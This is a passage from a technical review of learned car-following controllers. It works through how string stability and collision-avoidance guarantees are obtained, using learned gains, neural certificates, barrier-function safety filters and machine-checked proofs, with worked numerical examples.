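Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, used this in a model called KIDL. They described 10,000 driving situations to DeepSeek V2.5, a large language model, and asked it five times for each what acceleration a driver would choose. The most frequent answer became the training example for a small network. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

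L = L_imitation + 5000·C_mon + 0.9·C_str

L_imitation measures how far the network's outputs are from the language model's answers. C_mon penalises responses in the wrong direction, such as accelerating less when the gap grows. For C_str, the program looks for combinations of speed and gap at which the network would hold its speed, evaluates the string stability criterion at each, and penalises the lowest value if it is negative.

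The network was string-unstable at every steady state without C_str and string-stable at all of them with it. Wang and colleagues then simulated a line of 100 cars whose first car slowed at 0.5 m/s² for 3 s and sped up again. With C_str, the dip in speed shrank as it passed down the line, instead of growing as it did without the term.

The term also made the model slightly more realistic. Wang and colleagues compared simulated gaps with recorded ones on three sets of motorway data, and the combined error fell from 5.832 to 5.585. IDM, fitted to the data set that suited it best, had an error of 6.218. The weight of 0.9 was a compromise, because the error was lowest at 0.6, where the network was still unstable. We should expect some conflict between realism and stability, because human traffic is often string-unstable and a stable model cannot match it exactly.

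The result at 0.6 also means that including the term does not guarantee string stability. The finished network has to be checked, which is possible here, but the check covers only small deviations from a finite number of steady states. The training situations also cover only approach rates of up to 5 m/s. A car that cuts in at 90 km/h ahead of one at 120 km/h produces an approach rate of 8.3 m/s, so the training data contains no examples of this.

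The same comparison gives some evidence about using IDM as a training target, because Wang and colleagues included networks that combine recorded driving with constraints from IDM. These networks had between 76 and 162 collisions in the simulations, depending on the training data, compared with between 127 and 249 for networks trained on the recordings alone. IDM and KIDL had none. The constraints may have made the networks more like IDM on average, but they did not give them IDM's protection against collisions.

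### Adding a learned correction to a car-following law

A residual policy keeps the car-following law in the controller and adds a learned correction c to its output:

dv/dt = f(s, v, v_l) + c

In *Traffic expertise meets residual RL*, Sheng, Huang and Chen (2024) add a learned correction to a hand-written speed controller, mainly so that training starts from a controller that already works. They aim to smooth stop-and-go waves with a single automated car. The speed controller comes from earlier field experiments, and IDM appears only in the virtual traffic that supplies extra training data. They prove results about how well the policy learns, but these put no limit on the gap.

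The obvious way to preserve the properties of the original law is to keep the correction small. For IDM, this works less well than one might expect. In steady driving the total acceleration is zero, so

a·[1 − (v/v0)⁴ − (s∗/s)²] + c = 0

and the car settles at a gap of

s = s∗ / √(1 − (v/v0)⁴ + c/a)

The table gives the settled gaps for a = 1 m/s², T = 1 s, s0 = 2 m and v0 = 120 km/h when the network adds a constant correction of at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction.

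| Speed | c = −0.5 m/s² | No correction | c = +0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 25.1 m | 17.4 m | 14.1 m |
| 30 m/s | No steady gap | 54.6 m | 34.8 m |

At 15 m/s, a correction of +0.5 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice, reduces the time gap from 1.02 to 0.80 s. With equal brakes and a reaction time of 1 s, Gipps' inequality requires a gap of 17 m, so the corrected car breaks a rule that plain IDM satisfies. At 30 m/s, the same correction shortens the gap by almost 20 m. A correction of −0.5 m/s² lengthens the gap, but the car can then no longer hold 30 m/s even on an empty road and settles at about 28 m/s.

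The gap shrinks this much because IDM responds weakly to changes in it. Near the settled gap at 15 m/s, each metre changes the acceleration by only about 0.11 m/s², so the car moves several metres closer before IDM cancels the correction. To keep the gap from shrinking by more than 1 m, the designer would have to limit the correction to about 0.12 m/s², which leaves the network little influence over the acceleration. Raising a to 2 m/s² helps somewhat, as the car then settles at 15.5 m instead of 14.1 m.

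The proof that IDM keeps a positive gap holds under any bounded correction, because the model's braking eventually exceeds the correction. However, the proof still assumes that the car can brake without limit.

Limiting the size of the correction does not ensure string stability either, because a small correction can still change steeply with the gap. In the earlier example at 15 m/s, IDM with a = 2 m/s² was stable because the left side of the criterion was 0.54 and the right side was 0.44. Suppose a correction is zero at the settled gap and rises by 0.06 m/s² for each extra metre. Its size never exceeds 0.12 m/s² within 2 m of the settled gap, but it raises the right side to 0.56, which makes the line of cars unstable.

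### Letting the network choose the gains

One way around both problems is to let the network adjust the parameters of a simple law instead of adding to its output. Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, do this with the law

u = k_x·(s − s0 − T·v) + k_v·(v_l − v) + k_a·a_l

Here u is the commanded acceleration and a_l is the leader's acceleration 0.2 s earlier, which connected cars can transmit. The time gap T is 1.1 s and s0 is 2 m. At every step, the network outputs the three gains k_x, k_v and k_a.

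They were responding to a weakness in an earlier design by Yue and colleagues (2024), which combined a network's output with a linear controller's. That design applied the frequency-domain condition for string stability only to the linear controller, so it guaranteed nothing about the combined output.

Adjusting the gains does not let the network change the gap at which the car settles. In steady driving, the speed difference and the leader's acceleration are both zero, so the command is zero only when the gap is s0 + v·T. At 15 m/s, that is 18.5 m for any positive k_x.

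The gains also make string stability easy to check. For slow oscillations, the condition is

k_x·T² + 2·k_v·T + 2·k_a ≥ 2

This is the inequality that the commercial cruise-control systems did not satisfy, with an extra term for the leader's acceleration. For example, gains of k_x = 0.3 and k_v = 0.6 give 1.68 on the left side, which is too low. Adding k_a = 0.2 raises it to 2.08. A further condition covers faster oscillations and accounts for the 0.2 s delay and the car's lag in carrying out commands.

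If the network's gains fail the test, a program searches a small box of values around them and widens the box until it finds gains that pass, which keeps the change small. If the search reaches its limit without finding any, the program uses the original, unstable gains, so the procedure does not guarantee that every step passes. A designer could solve this by having the program switch to a fixed set of stable gains instead.

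Yi and colleagues trained the policy on 900 recorded pairs of cars from the I-80 freeway in California and tested it on another 386. The two comparison policies, TD3 and DDPG, are named after their learning algorithms and output the acceleration directly. The damping ratio in the table compares the follower's accelerations over a whole recording with the leader's, so a value below 1 means the follower drove more calmly.

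| Follower | Steps that meet the criterion | Mean damping ratio | Recordings with a ratio below 1 | Mean squared jerk (m²/s⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gains | 100% | 0.71 | 98% | 0.31 |
| TD3 | Cannot be calculated | 0.88 | 79% | 0.51 |
| DDPG | Cannot be calculated | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |
| Linear law with fixed gains | 0% | 1.01 | 7% | 0.84 |
| Human driver | Cannot be calculated | 1.04 | 48% | 0.68 |

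The learned gains did best in every column. The three learned policies kept similar average distances of about 1.4 s, so the calmer driving did not come from staying further back. But the fixed gains failed the criterion at every step, which makes them a weak baseline. A comparison with a linear law using well-chosen fixed gains would have shown how much of the improvement is due to learning.

Changing the reward weights clearly affected safety and comfort but had almost no effect on damping. When Yi and colleagues raised the safety weight from a third to 0.6, a measure of near-collisions fell from 0.32 to 0.19, and mean squared jerk rose from 0.31 to 0.41. The damping ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 across all the weights they tried. Designers can therefore use the reward to set trade-offs that depend on preference, and rely on the law and the search for string stability.

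The policy met the criterion throughout, but 2% of the recordings had a ratio above 1. Yi and colleagues attribute most of these to the starting conditions. A car that starts too far back has to accelerate to catch up, even if its leader drives steadily, and the criterion covers only disturbances that come from the leader. In a separate simulation with braking of up to 7.6 m/s², every car in a line of 100 had a ratio below 1.

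The criterion also assumes fixed gains, but the network can change them every 0.1 s. In almost steady driving, smooth changes hardly matter because the gains multiply deviations that are close to zero. During hard braking the deviations are large, and a sequence of gains that each pass the test can still amplify a disturbance. The stability argument also assumes non-negative gains, although the listed range runs from −2 to 2. With a negative k_x, the car would brake when it was too far back, so an implementation should exclude such values.

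### A correction with a bounded gain

A designer can also keep the learned correction but limit how strongly it responds to its inputs. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar, September 2026) describes such a design. A linear controller provides most of the control. A disturbance observer compares the car's actual acceleration with the predicted one and cancels most of the difference. The learned part is a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of network with memory whose gain is capped when its weights satisfy a matrix inequality. After training, a program moves the weights to nearby values that satisfy the inequality.

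Gain has a precise meaning here. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all time steps, and the gain is the largest possible ratio between the size of the output and the size of the input. Let X be the size of the car's deviation from steady following, M the size of the learned correction and D the size of the disturbance that the observer fails to cancel. If the car without the network has a gain of γ_d and the network has a gain of γ_m, then

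X ≤ γ_d·(M + D)

M ≤ γ_m·(X + D)

Inserting the second line into the first and solving for X gives

X ≤ D · γ_d·(1 + γ_m) / (1 − γ_d·γ_m)

provided that γ_d·γ_m is less than 1. Under this condition, a deviation causes a correction, the correction causes a further deviation, and each round is smaller than the last. Control engineers call this a small-gain argument. A stricter condition of the same type covers the whole line of vehicles, with a bound that does not depend on how many there are.

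The argument rules out the constant correction of 0.5 m/s² from the IDM example, because a constant signal that never ends has infinite size. After a disturbance of finite size, the correction must die away, and the car returns to its intended gap.

However, the learned correction cannot improve the guaranteed bound. If γ_d is 2, the bound is 2·D without the network and rises to 5·D with a network gain of 0.25. The theorem limits the harm the network can do in the worst case, but any benefit has to be demonstrated experimentally.

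Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on three 4 kg model vehicles, a leader and two followers, with a time gap of 1 s. The network had only one memory state and two nonlinear units. It reduced the typical error in the gap from 21.7 to 12.8 cm for the first follower and from 13.6 to 11.9 cm for the second. Speed errors fell by about 30% for both. Two followers are too few to show much about string stability. The paper also gives no values for γ_d and γ_m, so it is unclear how much the condition restricted learning.

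The most important assumption for a car is that it carries out every command exactly, with no limit on the force or on how quickly the force changes. Delgado and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It may be good enough in gentle driving, but in an emergency stop the brakes reach their limit and the proof no longer applies to the car. Adding a written braking limit to this controller also removes the guarantee whenever that limit takes effect.

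### Neural certificates for string stability

In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the reviewers of IDM) include the limits on the controller's output in their verification and allow the policy to be an ordinary neural network. Their method requires heavy computation and several assumptions about the vehicles.

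Their certificate is a second network that calculates, for each vehicle i, a number V_i. This is zero in steady driving and grows with the deviation from it. For a vehicle that responds only to its leader, the certificate has to satisfy

V_i(next step) ≤ γ_1·V_i + γ_2·V_leader + ψ·|d_i|

where d_i is an outside disturbance, ψ is a constant, and γ_1 and γ_2 add up to at most 1 − ε for some positive ε. Let V_max be the largest V in the line and d_max the largest disturbance. Every vehicle's next value is then at most (1 − ε)·V_max + ψ·d_max. Repeating this over k steps gives

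V_max(k) ≤ (1 − ε)^k · V_max(0) + (ψ/ε)·d_max

The number of vehicles does not appear, so a disturbance cannot grow without limit, however long the line is. With ε = 0.05, for example, the contribution of the initial deviation falls to a tenth after 45 steps.

The policy and the certificate train together. The loss also keeps the new policy close to the original one, to preserve its performance. A verification program then searches the whole permitted range of states for a point where the inequality fails. If it finds one, 20 slightly altered copies of that point are added to the training data and training resumes. The process ends when the program finds no more violations, which took two rounds for a line of cars.

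The verifier needs a model of how the vehicles move, and this model is itself a network trained on data. Zhou and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold with a margin δ that covers the model's error:

δ ≥ L_V · [ê + ½·(L_f + L_m)·(1 + L_π)·|Δ|]

The term ê is the largest error found on a grid of test points, and |Δ| is the diagonal of one grid cell. The other symbols are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate (L_V), the real vehicle (L_f), the model (L_m) and the policy (L_π). A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so together these constants limit how much larger the error can be between grid points than on them.

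A program can calculate upper bounds on these constants for the networks. For the real vehicle, Zhou and colleagues assume that the constant is known from physics, which is plausible for an engine and brakes but harder to justify for the human drivers in the line, whose behaviour they treat as unknown. Even IDM has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the range of states excludes very small gaps, because its braking rises more and more steeply as the gap closes.

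The grid also takes a lot of computation. If the model has five inputs, such as the gap and speed of each of two vehicles, plus a disturbance, halving the grid spacing requires 32 times as many points.

The margin also makes the condition impossible to satisfy at the steady state. Every V and the disturbance are zero there, so the inequality with the margin would require V_i to be at most −δ at the next step, but V_i cannot be negative. A verifier therefore has to exclude a small region around the steady state. Inside that region, one can conclude at most that deviations stay small, and a smaller region requires a more accurate model.

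In simulation, the method corrected a serious fault that would not have shown up in a mild test. Zhou and colleagues made the speed oscillate with a period of 15 s and measured the largest factor by which the oscillation grew from one vehicle to the next.

| Policy | Oscillation of 4 m/s | Oscillation of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned policy | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Earlier certificate method | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
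| Verified policy | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

The original policy looks almost stable at 4 m/s but more than quadruples the oscillation at 7 m/s. The criterion from the previous section could not predict this because it covers only small deviations. All these results come from simulation.

Verification remains practical for long lines of vehicles because those with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours can share a certificate. For ten vehicles, sharing certificates reduced training and verification time from about 30 minutes to 18. For 50 vehicles it still took 18 minutes, whereas verifying every vehicle separately exceeded a four-hour limit.

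The certificate applies only to the exact network that the verifier checked and the range of states it searched, so the network must be verified again after any retraining. A cut-in can instantly shorten the gap to a value outside that range, where the certificate does not guarantee that the policy will brake in time.

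## Correcting the policy's action at run time

A safety filter lowers the policy's acceleration whenever it would take the car out of the envelope. The filter uses no information about the network, so it works unchanged after retraining and in situations absent from the training data. Its guarantee depends on the formula that sets the limit and on whether the car can brake as hard as that formula requires.

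### Taking the lower of two accelerations

The simplest filter computes what a car-following model would do and uses the result as a ceiling:

u = min(u_policy, u_model)

Here u is the acceleration the car carries out. In the motorway example, IDM gives a deceleration of 2.1 m/s² when the leader has slowed to 25 m/s. The car brakes at this rate even if the policy's action would hold its speed, but if the policy outputs a stronger deceleration, such as 3 m/s², the car uses that instead.

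The filtered car keeps the model's properties that depend only on an upper limit on acceleration. Its acceleration never exceeds a. The proof that IDM keeps a positive gap, which assumes unlimited braking, also applies to the filtered car because it requires only that the car brake at least as hard as the model.

The filter still lets the policy brake at full force on an empty road, which endangers the car behind. A designer can prevent this by limiting the policy's own braking to a comfortable level, say 3.5 m/s², before taking the minimum. The car then brakes harder than that only when the car-following model's limit requires it to avoid a collision. The filter also does not preserve string stability, because the policy alone determines how the car responds to its leader whenever the policy's acceleration is lower than the model's.

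IDM is also a very restrictive upper limit on acceleration. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at the same speed, has a time gap of almost 1.3 s, which is longer than IDM's setting of 1 s. IDM still brakes at 0.3 m/s², so the filter would make the car drop back towards IDM's equilibrium gap of 55 m.

### A ceiling from the time gap

A control barrier function gives a ceiling that interferes less. The previous section used one for a training penalty, but here it sets a limit that the policy cannot exceed. The filter keeps the function h, which is non-negative in safe states, from shrinking too quickly:

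dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. If h is 10 m and γ is 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 5 m/s. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it there.

The obvious choice for car-following is a minimum time gap:

h = s − s0 − T·v

The gap changes at the rate v_l − v and the speed at the rate u, so

dh/dt = v_l − v − T·u

Inserting this into the condition and solving for u gives

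u ≤ [v_l − v + γ·(s − s0 − T·v)] / T

The filter still applies the lower of the policy's acceleration and an upper limit, but the limit is now the right-hand side. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) derive the same kind of filter, with the sign reversed, for an object approaching a wall. Positive acceleration points away from the wall in their coordinates, so their filter applies the higher value. They derive it by finding the smallest change to the desired command that satisfies the condition.

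The ceiling has the same form as the linear law researchers fitted to commercial cruise control, with k1 = γ/T and k2 = 1/T. These gains satisfy the string stability criterion for any γ, because T·(k1·T + 2·k2) equals γ·T + 2. Without delay, a line of cars all driving at this ceiling therefore does not amplify small disturbances.

The ceiling also works well in steady following. If the car is at the boundary h = 0 and its leader brakes, the required braking builds up gradually and never exceeds the leader's.

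The barrier can wrongly classify a fast approach as safe. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s, its leader travels at 10 m/s, T is 1.5 s and s0 is 2 m. At the boundary, the gap is 47 m and the acceleration ceiling is −20/1.5, or −13.3 m/s². Tyres cannot deliver that much braking even on a dry road, yet h is zero, so the barrier classifies the state as safe. If both cars now braked at 8 m/s², the follower would need 56 m to stop and the leader 6 m. They would collide because the gap is less than the 50 m difference.

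A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier. If the policy would hold 30 m/s behind the same leader, a filter with γ = 1 per second intervenes 20 m before the boundary, and braking peaks at 5.9 m/s². With γ = 5 per second, it intervenes only 4 m before the boundary, and braking peaks at 9.8 m/s². No value of γ helps when a slower car cuts in and immediately puts the follower at the boundary.

### A ceiling from the stopping distance

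The safe-distance inequality from the section on following distance leads to a better barrier:

h = s − s0 − v·Δt − v²/(2B) + v_l²/(2B_l)

As before, Δt is the reaction time, B the braking that the follower is sure to achieve and B_l the leader's hardest braking. With a_l for the leader's acceleration, the derivative is

dh/dt = v_l·(1 + a_l/B_l) − v − u·(Δt + v/B)

The worst case is a leader that brakes at B_l, which makes the first term zero. At the boundary, h must not shrink, so

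u ≤ −B·v / (B·Δt + v)

The required braking is always below B. With B = 8 m/s² and Δt = 1 s, it is 6.3 m/s² at 30 m/s and 4.4 m/s² at 10 m/s. It does not depend on the leader's speed, so a faster approach increases the minimum gap rather than the required braking.

The table compares the two barriers at their boundaries, with a follower at 30 m/s and B_l also 8 m/s².

| Leader's speed | Barrier | Gap at the boundary | Braking if the leader holds its speed | Braking if the leader brakes fully |
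|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Time gap, 1.5 s | 47 m | 13.3 m/s² | 13.3 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | Stopping distance | 82 m | 4.2 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | Time gap, 1.5 s | 47 m | None | Rises from 0 to 7.3 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | Stopping distance | 32 m | None | 6.3 m/s² |

The stopping-distance barrier also has recursive feasibility, which means that a filter with an allowed action now will have one at every later step. To see why, insert full braking, u = −B, into the derivative:

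dh/dt = v_l·(1 + a_l/B_l) + B·Δt

Neither term can be negative, so full braking satisfies the condition at every state with h ≥ 0. The filter keeps h non-negative, so full braking also satisfies the condition at every later step. The time-gap barrier lacks this property for a car with limited brakes, as the fast approach shows.

The result relies on the inequality's assumptions that the follower's brakes deliver B, that the leader brakes no harder than B_l, and that B does not exceed B_l. The last assumption is needed because a follower with better brakes can hit its leader before either has stopped.

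Away from the boundary, the ceiling also depends on the leader's acceleration, which the car has to estimate. The car can instead assume that the leader is always braking fully, but this makes the filter much stricter. With γ = 1 per second, a car at 30 m/s could then hold its speed only if its gap were at least 30 m longer than the minimum.

### Recursive feasibility for groups of vehicles

Stopping distance has no simple formula when there are many vehicles on curved roads. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) developed a filter for this case in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They point out that barrier filters usually account only for the near future. A common version lets the safety margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction λ per time step, whatever the speed.

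A car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in each 0.1 s step. With λ = 0.5, the filter does not intervene until the margin falls to about 2.8 m, but the car needs 16 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Even with λ = 0.1, the filter does not intervene until the margin is about 14 m. In both cases, no permitted action satisfies the condition by then.

Xu and colleagues instead predict what would happen if every vehicle braked as hard as it can along its route until all had stopped. The backup value is the smallest clearance in this prediction. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's that reduces the backup value by no more than the fraction λ. Full braking always passes this test because the prediction is based on it. By induction, a group of vehicles that starts with a non-negative backup value and safe clearances always has an allowed action.

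At each step, each vehicle calculates its own correction from a single broadcast of positions, speeds and routes. Each pair of vehicles splits the permitted loss of clearance, and the one approaching from behind gets the larger share. The vehicle finds a candidate action with a fast approximate calculation, then tests it with an exact check. If the action fails, the vehicle tries up to three repairs, and it brakes fully if none of them passes.

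The test used ten deliberately unsafe policies on simulated maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 60 one-minute runs for each filter.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | Not applicable |
| One-step condition with the same geometry | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | Not reported |
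| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | Not reported |
| Full braking whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter found no allowed action. Modelling the vehicles' shapes more accurately did not prevent this. The new filter, which looks ahead to standstill, had no collisions even with rougher shapes, so looking ahead mattered more than geometric precision. The calculation took about 13 ms of the 100 ms available per step.

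The proof assumes that all vehicles run the filter, communicate without delay and move exactly as the model predicts. It covers only the instants when the program updates, not the motion between updates. It does not cover human drivers, pedestrians or cyclists.

### A machine-checked filter for a neural highway controller

A real car keeps moving between its controller's updates, so a filter also needs to be safe during those gaps. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a filter safe for the continuous motion as well. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement.

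Their model has two cars on one straight lane. The controlled car decides on a new acceleration at least once every Δt seconds, at irregular intervals if necessary. The other car may do anything within its physical limits at any time. If the controlled car is behind, it may use an acceleration u only if it could still stop safely after keeping u for the whole interval. When the car is still moving at the end of the interval and u is not already harder braking than B, the condition is

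s > v·Δt + u·Δt²/2 + (v + u·Δt)²/(2B) − v_l²/(2B_l)

This is the RSS distance with the proposed acceleration in place of the largest possible one. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with Δt = 1 s, B = 6 m/s² and B_l = 8 m/s², holding the speed requires a gap of 49 m, accelerating at 1 m/s² requires 54 m and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 60 m. With a gap of 55 m, the filter would allow the first two actions and reject the third.

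If an action fails the condition, the car must brake at B or harder. KeYmaera X confirmed that if the cars start far enough apart, they never collide on a trip of any length. A mirrored proof covers the case where the controlled car is in front and has to accelerate away from the car behind it.

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved model into a formula that a program can evaluate for each action. Prebet and colleagues used the formula in three ways:

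- A monitor replaces any action that fails with braking.
- A shield goes through the network's options and takes the highest-ranked one that passes.
- A verifier searches the network itself for states in which it would choose an action that fails.

They applied all three to a small network trained in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator. The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. In 3.6 hours, the verifier listed 14,917 regions of states with unsafe choices. Simulations from sample points in these regions produced 538 crashes behind a leader controlled by IDM, and braking would have prevented every one. When the leader made an emergency stop instead, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

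IDM traffic was part of the cause. An IDM leader rarely brakes hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond to hard braking. The simulated car also had full braking power at all times, although the specification allowed for less.

The unfiltered network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 further runs in which the leader braked hard, although every run started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. It never crashed with either the monitor or the shield. The average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5, so the filter made the network safer in these runs without reducing its performance.

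Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network in harsher conditions, where other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. The network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions led to thousands of crashes.

A few crashes occurred even though the car braked fully from a state the proof covers. The simulator caused these crashes by moving cars in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps.

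The proof also assumes one lane, exact measurements, brakes that deliver B and another car that brakes no harder than B_l. An action can also mean something different in the model than in the car. In the agents supplied with the original task, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. The shield normally checks that the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. The simulator deviated from these assumptions so often that this check would have switched the shield off most of the time, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the state was within the proved range.

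### A safe-distance rule with lane changes

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use a similar rule for a policy that can also change lanes. The program checks whether the cars ahead and behind, in both the current lane and the next one, are at a safe distance. For each of the 16 possible results, a table lists which of four actions are allowed: speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lane. For example, if only the car ahead in the current lane is too close, the policy may slow down or change lane.

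When the policy's top-ranked action is not on the list, the program uses another network trained without that action, and if necessary a third trained without both rejected actions. The system has 11 such networks. Yan and colleagues chose this approach over a hand-written controller to avoid the sudden changes in behaviour that occur when a car switches between very different controllers.

In normal two-lane traffic, the system had no collisions. A comparison system in which IDM took over from the policy in unsafe situations completed 89% of two-lane runs without a collision, but only 48% of merging runs. IDM considers only the vehicle ahead, which may explain the poor merging result.

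When the researchers also tested the system with cars that forced their way into its lane, it collided in 13.4% of multi-lane runs and 7.1% of two-lane runs. A forced lane change can leave the car with less than the safe distance before it can react, and no filter can guarantee safety once that happens.

If the cars ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change is unsafe, the table only allows the car to hold its speed, so a tailgater can prevent it from braking for the vehicle ahead. Full braking is always available in the proofs by Xu and colleagues and by Prebet and colleagues, but this table removes it when the car may need it most.

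The tests were also easier than motorway driving. The car's top speed was 10 m/s, and the program read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator.

### Abrupt interventions

A filter that acts only at the boundary can be safe but very uncomfortable. With the stopping-distance barrier at 30 m/s, an emergency stop by the leader can lower the acceleration ceiling from 0 to −6.3 m/s² within one step. If the step lasts 0.1 s, the magnitude of the jerk is 63 m/s³, about forty times the comfortable level given in Treiber and Kesting's textbook chapter.

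Lowering γ spreads the braking over a longer distance, but the filter then overrides the policy more often. Xu and colleagues observed this trade-off when they reduced their fraction λ from 0.5 to 0.1. The filter intervened earlier, which cut the number of vehicles reaching their exits from 1.20 to 1.02 per second, with no gain in safety.

Correcting an action as little as possible also helps, compared with replacing it with full braking, but it does not guarantee a smooth ride. Xu and colleagues compared their filtered policies with 1,264 recorded drivers on the Aachen roundabout. The policies had a shorter median travel time than the drivers (10.3 s compared with 12.0 s), but their jerk was about four times as high. Neither the reward nor the filter included a term for jerk.

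A designer can add a jerk limit to the filter, but must then increase the minimum gap. If braking builds up at 10 m/s³, the car takes 0.8 s to reach 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, this adds about 12 m to the stopping distance. Without that extra distance, the barrier would depend on braking that the jerk limit prevents.

After a cut-in, the car may be well inside the minimum gap, where h is negative. The condition dh/dt ≥ −γ·h then forces h to rise, and γ determines how quickly. In the earlier example, where a car moves in 10 m ahead and both cars travel at 120 km/h, h is about −25 m for the stopping-distance barrier. The filter brakes at 4.9 m/s² if γ is 1 per second, and at 1.5 m/s² if γ is 0.3. With the smaller γ, the car remains exposed for longer to an emergency stop by the leader.

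Moon and colleagues name cut-ins as one reason for their work on "graceful" barriers. By grace they mean a second layer of protection, and not gentle braking. They scale h so that it is 0 at the preferred distance and −1 at a collision. For a system whose speed the controller sets directly, the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h / (h + 1)

Near h = 0, this behaves like an ordinary barrier. As h approaches −1, the right-hand side grows without limit. They prove that a system that has already lost its preferred distance never reaches h = −1, and extend the result to systems controlled through acceleration.

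In their simulation, an object moves towards a wall at 25 m/s, starting 1 or 4 m away. It hits the wall with an ordinary barrier but not with the graceful one. Peak accelerations range from 200 to 5,500 m/s² because the example doesn't limit the control input. Stopping from 25 m/s within 4 m takes at least 78 m/s² with any controller, about ten times what a car's brakes can provide.

The proof has the same weakness as IDM's, since both rely on braking that increases without limit as the gap closes. For a car, the two layers could instead be the stopping distances under comfortable and full braking, which are given in the section on following distance.

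### Training with and without the filter

A policy trained without its safety filter can keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter keeps overruling. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings of this behaviour, called "chattering". In car-following, the policy would repeatedly accelerate towards the boundary, and the filter would brake each time.

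Training with the filter switched on avoids this mismatch but can make the policy dependent on the filter. If the filter corrects every dangerous action before it has consequences, the policy gets no training signal that the action is dangerous. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn in *CBF-RL* that a policy trained with only a filter may never learn the limit, so the filter has to stay on at run time.

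One proposal is to add a reward that penalises actions the filter would have to correct. A humanoid robot trained with both the filter and this reward climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without any filter at run time. Removing the filter makes sense for a robot with little computing power to spare, but it gives up the guarantee, because nothing then limits what the network does in a new situation. For one car following another, the filter is a single line of arithmetic, so a designer has little reason to remove it.

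Others reply that dependence is harmless if the filter always stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy without a safety term in the reward and leaves safety to a separately trained filter. Both filters are learned, so an engineer cannot read them as they could a stopping-distance formula. There is some evidence that policies adapt to a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made large corrections early in training and far fewer later.

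Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the performance that a policy can eventually reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The car carries out a safe action whatever the policy proposes, so the filtered policy cannot outperform the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available. The best filtered policy therefore performs as well as the best safe policy, and an algorithm that would find the optimum without a filter will also find it with one.

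The second step requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would make failure unavoidable. A barrier filter with a low γ is not perfect in this sense, because it also blocks safe actions that approach the boundary quickly. Lowering γ for comfort may therefore sacrifice some performance. The theorem also does not address how long training takes. Xu and colleagues point out that learning stalls where the filter turns many different proposals into the same action, because the results do not show which proposal was better.

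To fix this, they added a small penalty to the reward, proportional to each correction. They continued training the ten unsafe policies with this penalty and the filter on, and no collisions occurred during this training. Afterwards, the policies collided 0.04 times per km without the filter, down from 0.89. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%.

A policy that has adapted to its filter may still drive close to the limit, because the filter only penalises crossing it. On the roundabout, the policies were likely to enter ahead of a circulating car that was more than 1.4 s away, whereas human drivers waited for a gap of about 3.9 s. Accepting smaller gaps is efficient if the filter's braking values are correct, but it leaves little spare distance if they are too optimistic.

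## Allowing for sensor noise and delay

The formulas and filters described so far treat the gap and both cars' speeds as exact and up to date. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing (2006), in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, list instant reaction and exact inputs among the basic assumptions of such models. In a real car, these inputs are slightly wrong and out of date, and so is the leader's acceleration where a model uses it.

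### How wrong the readings are

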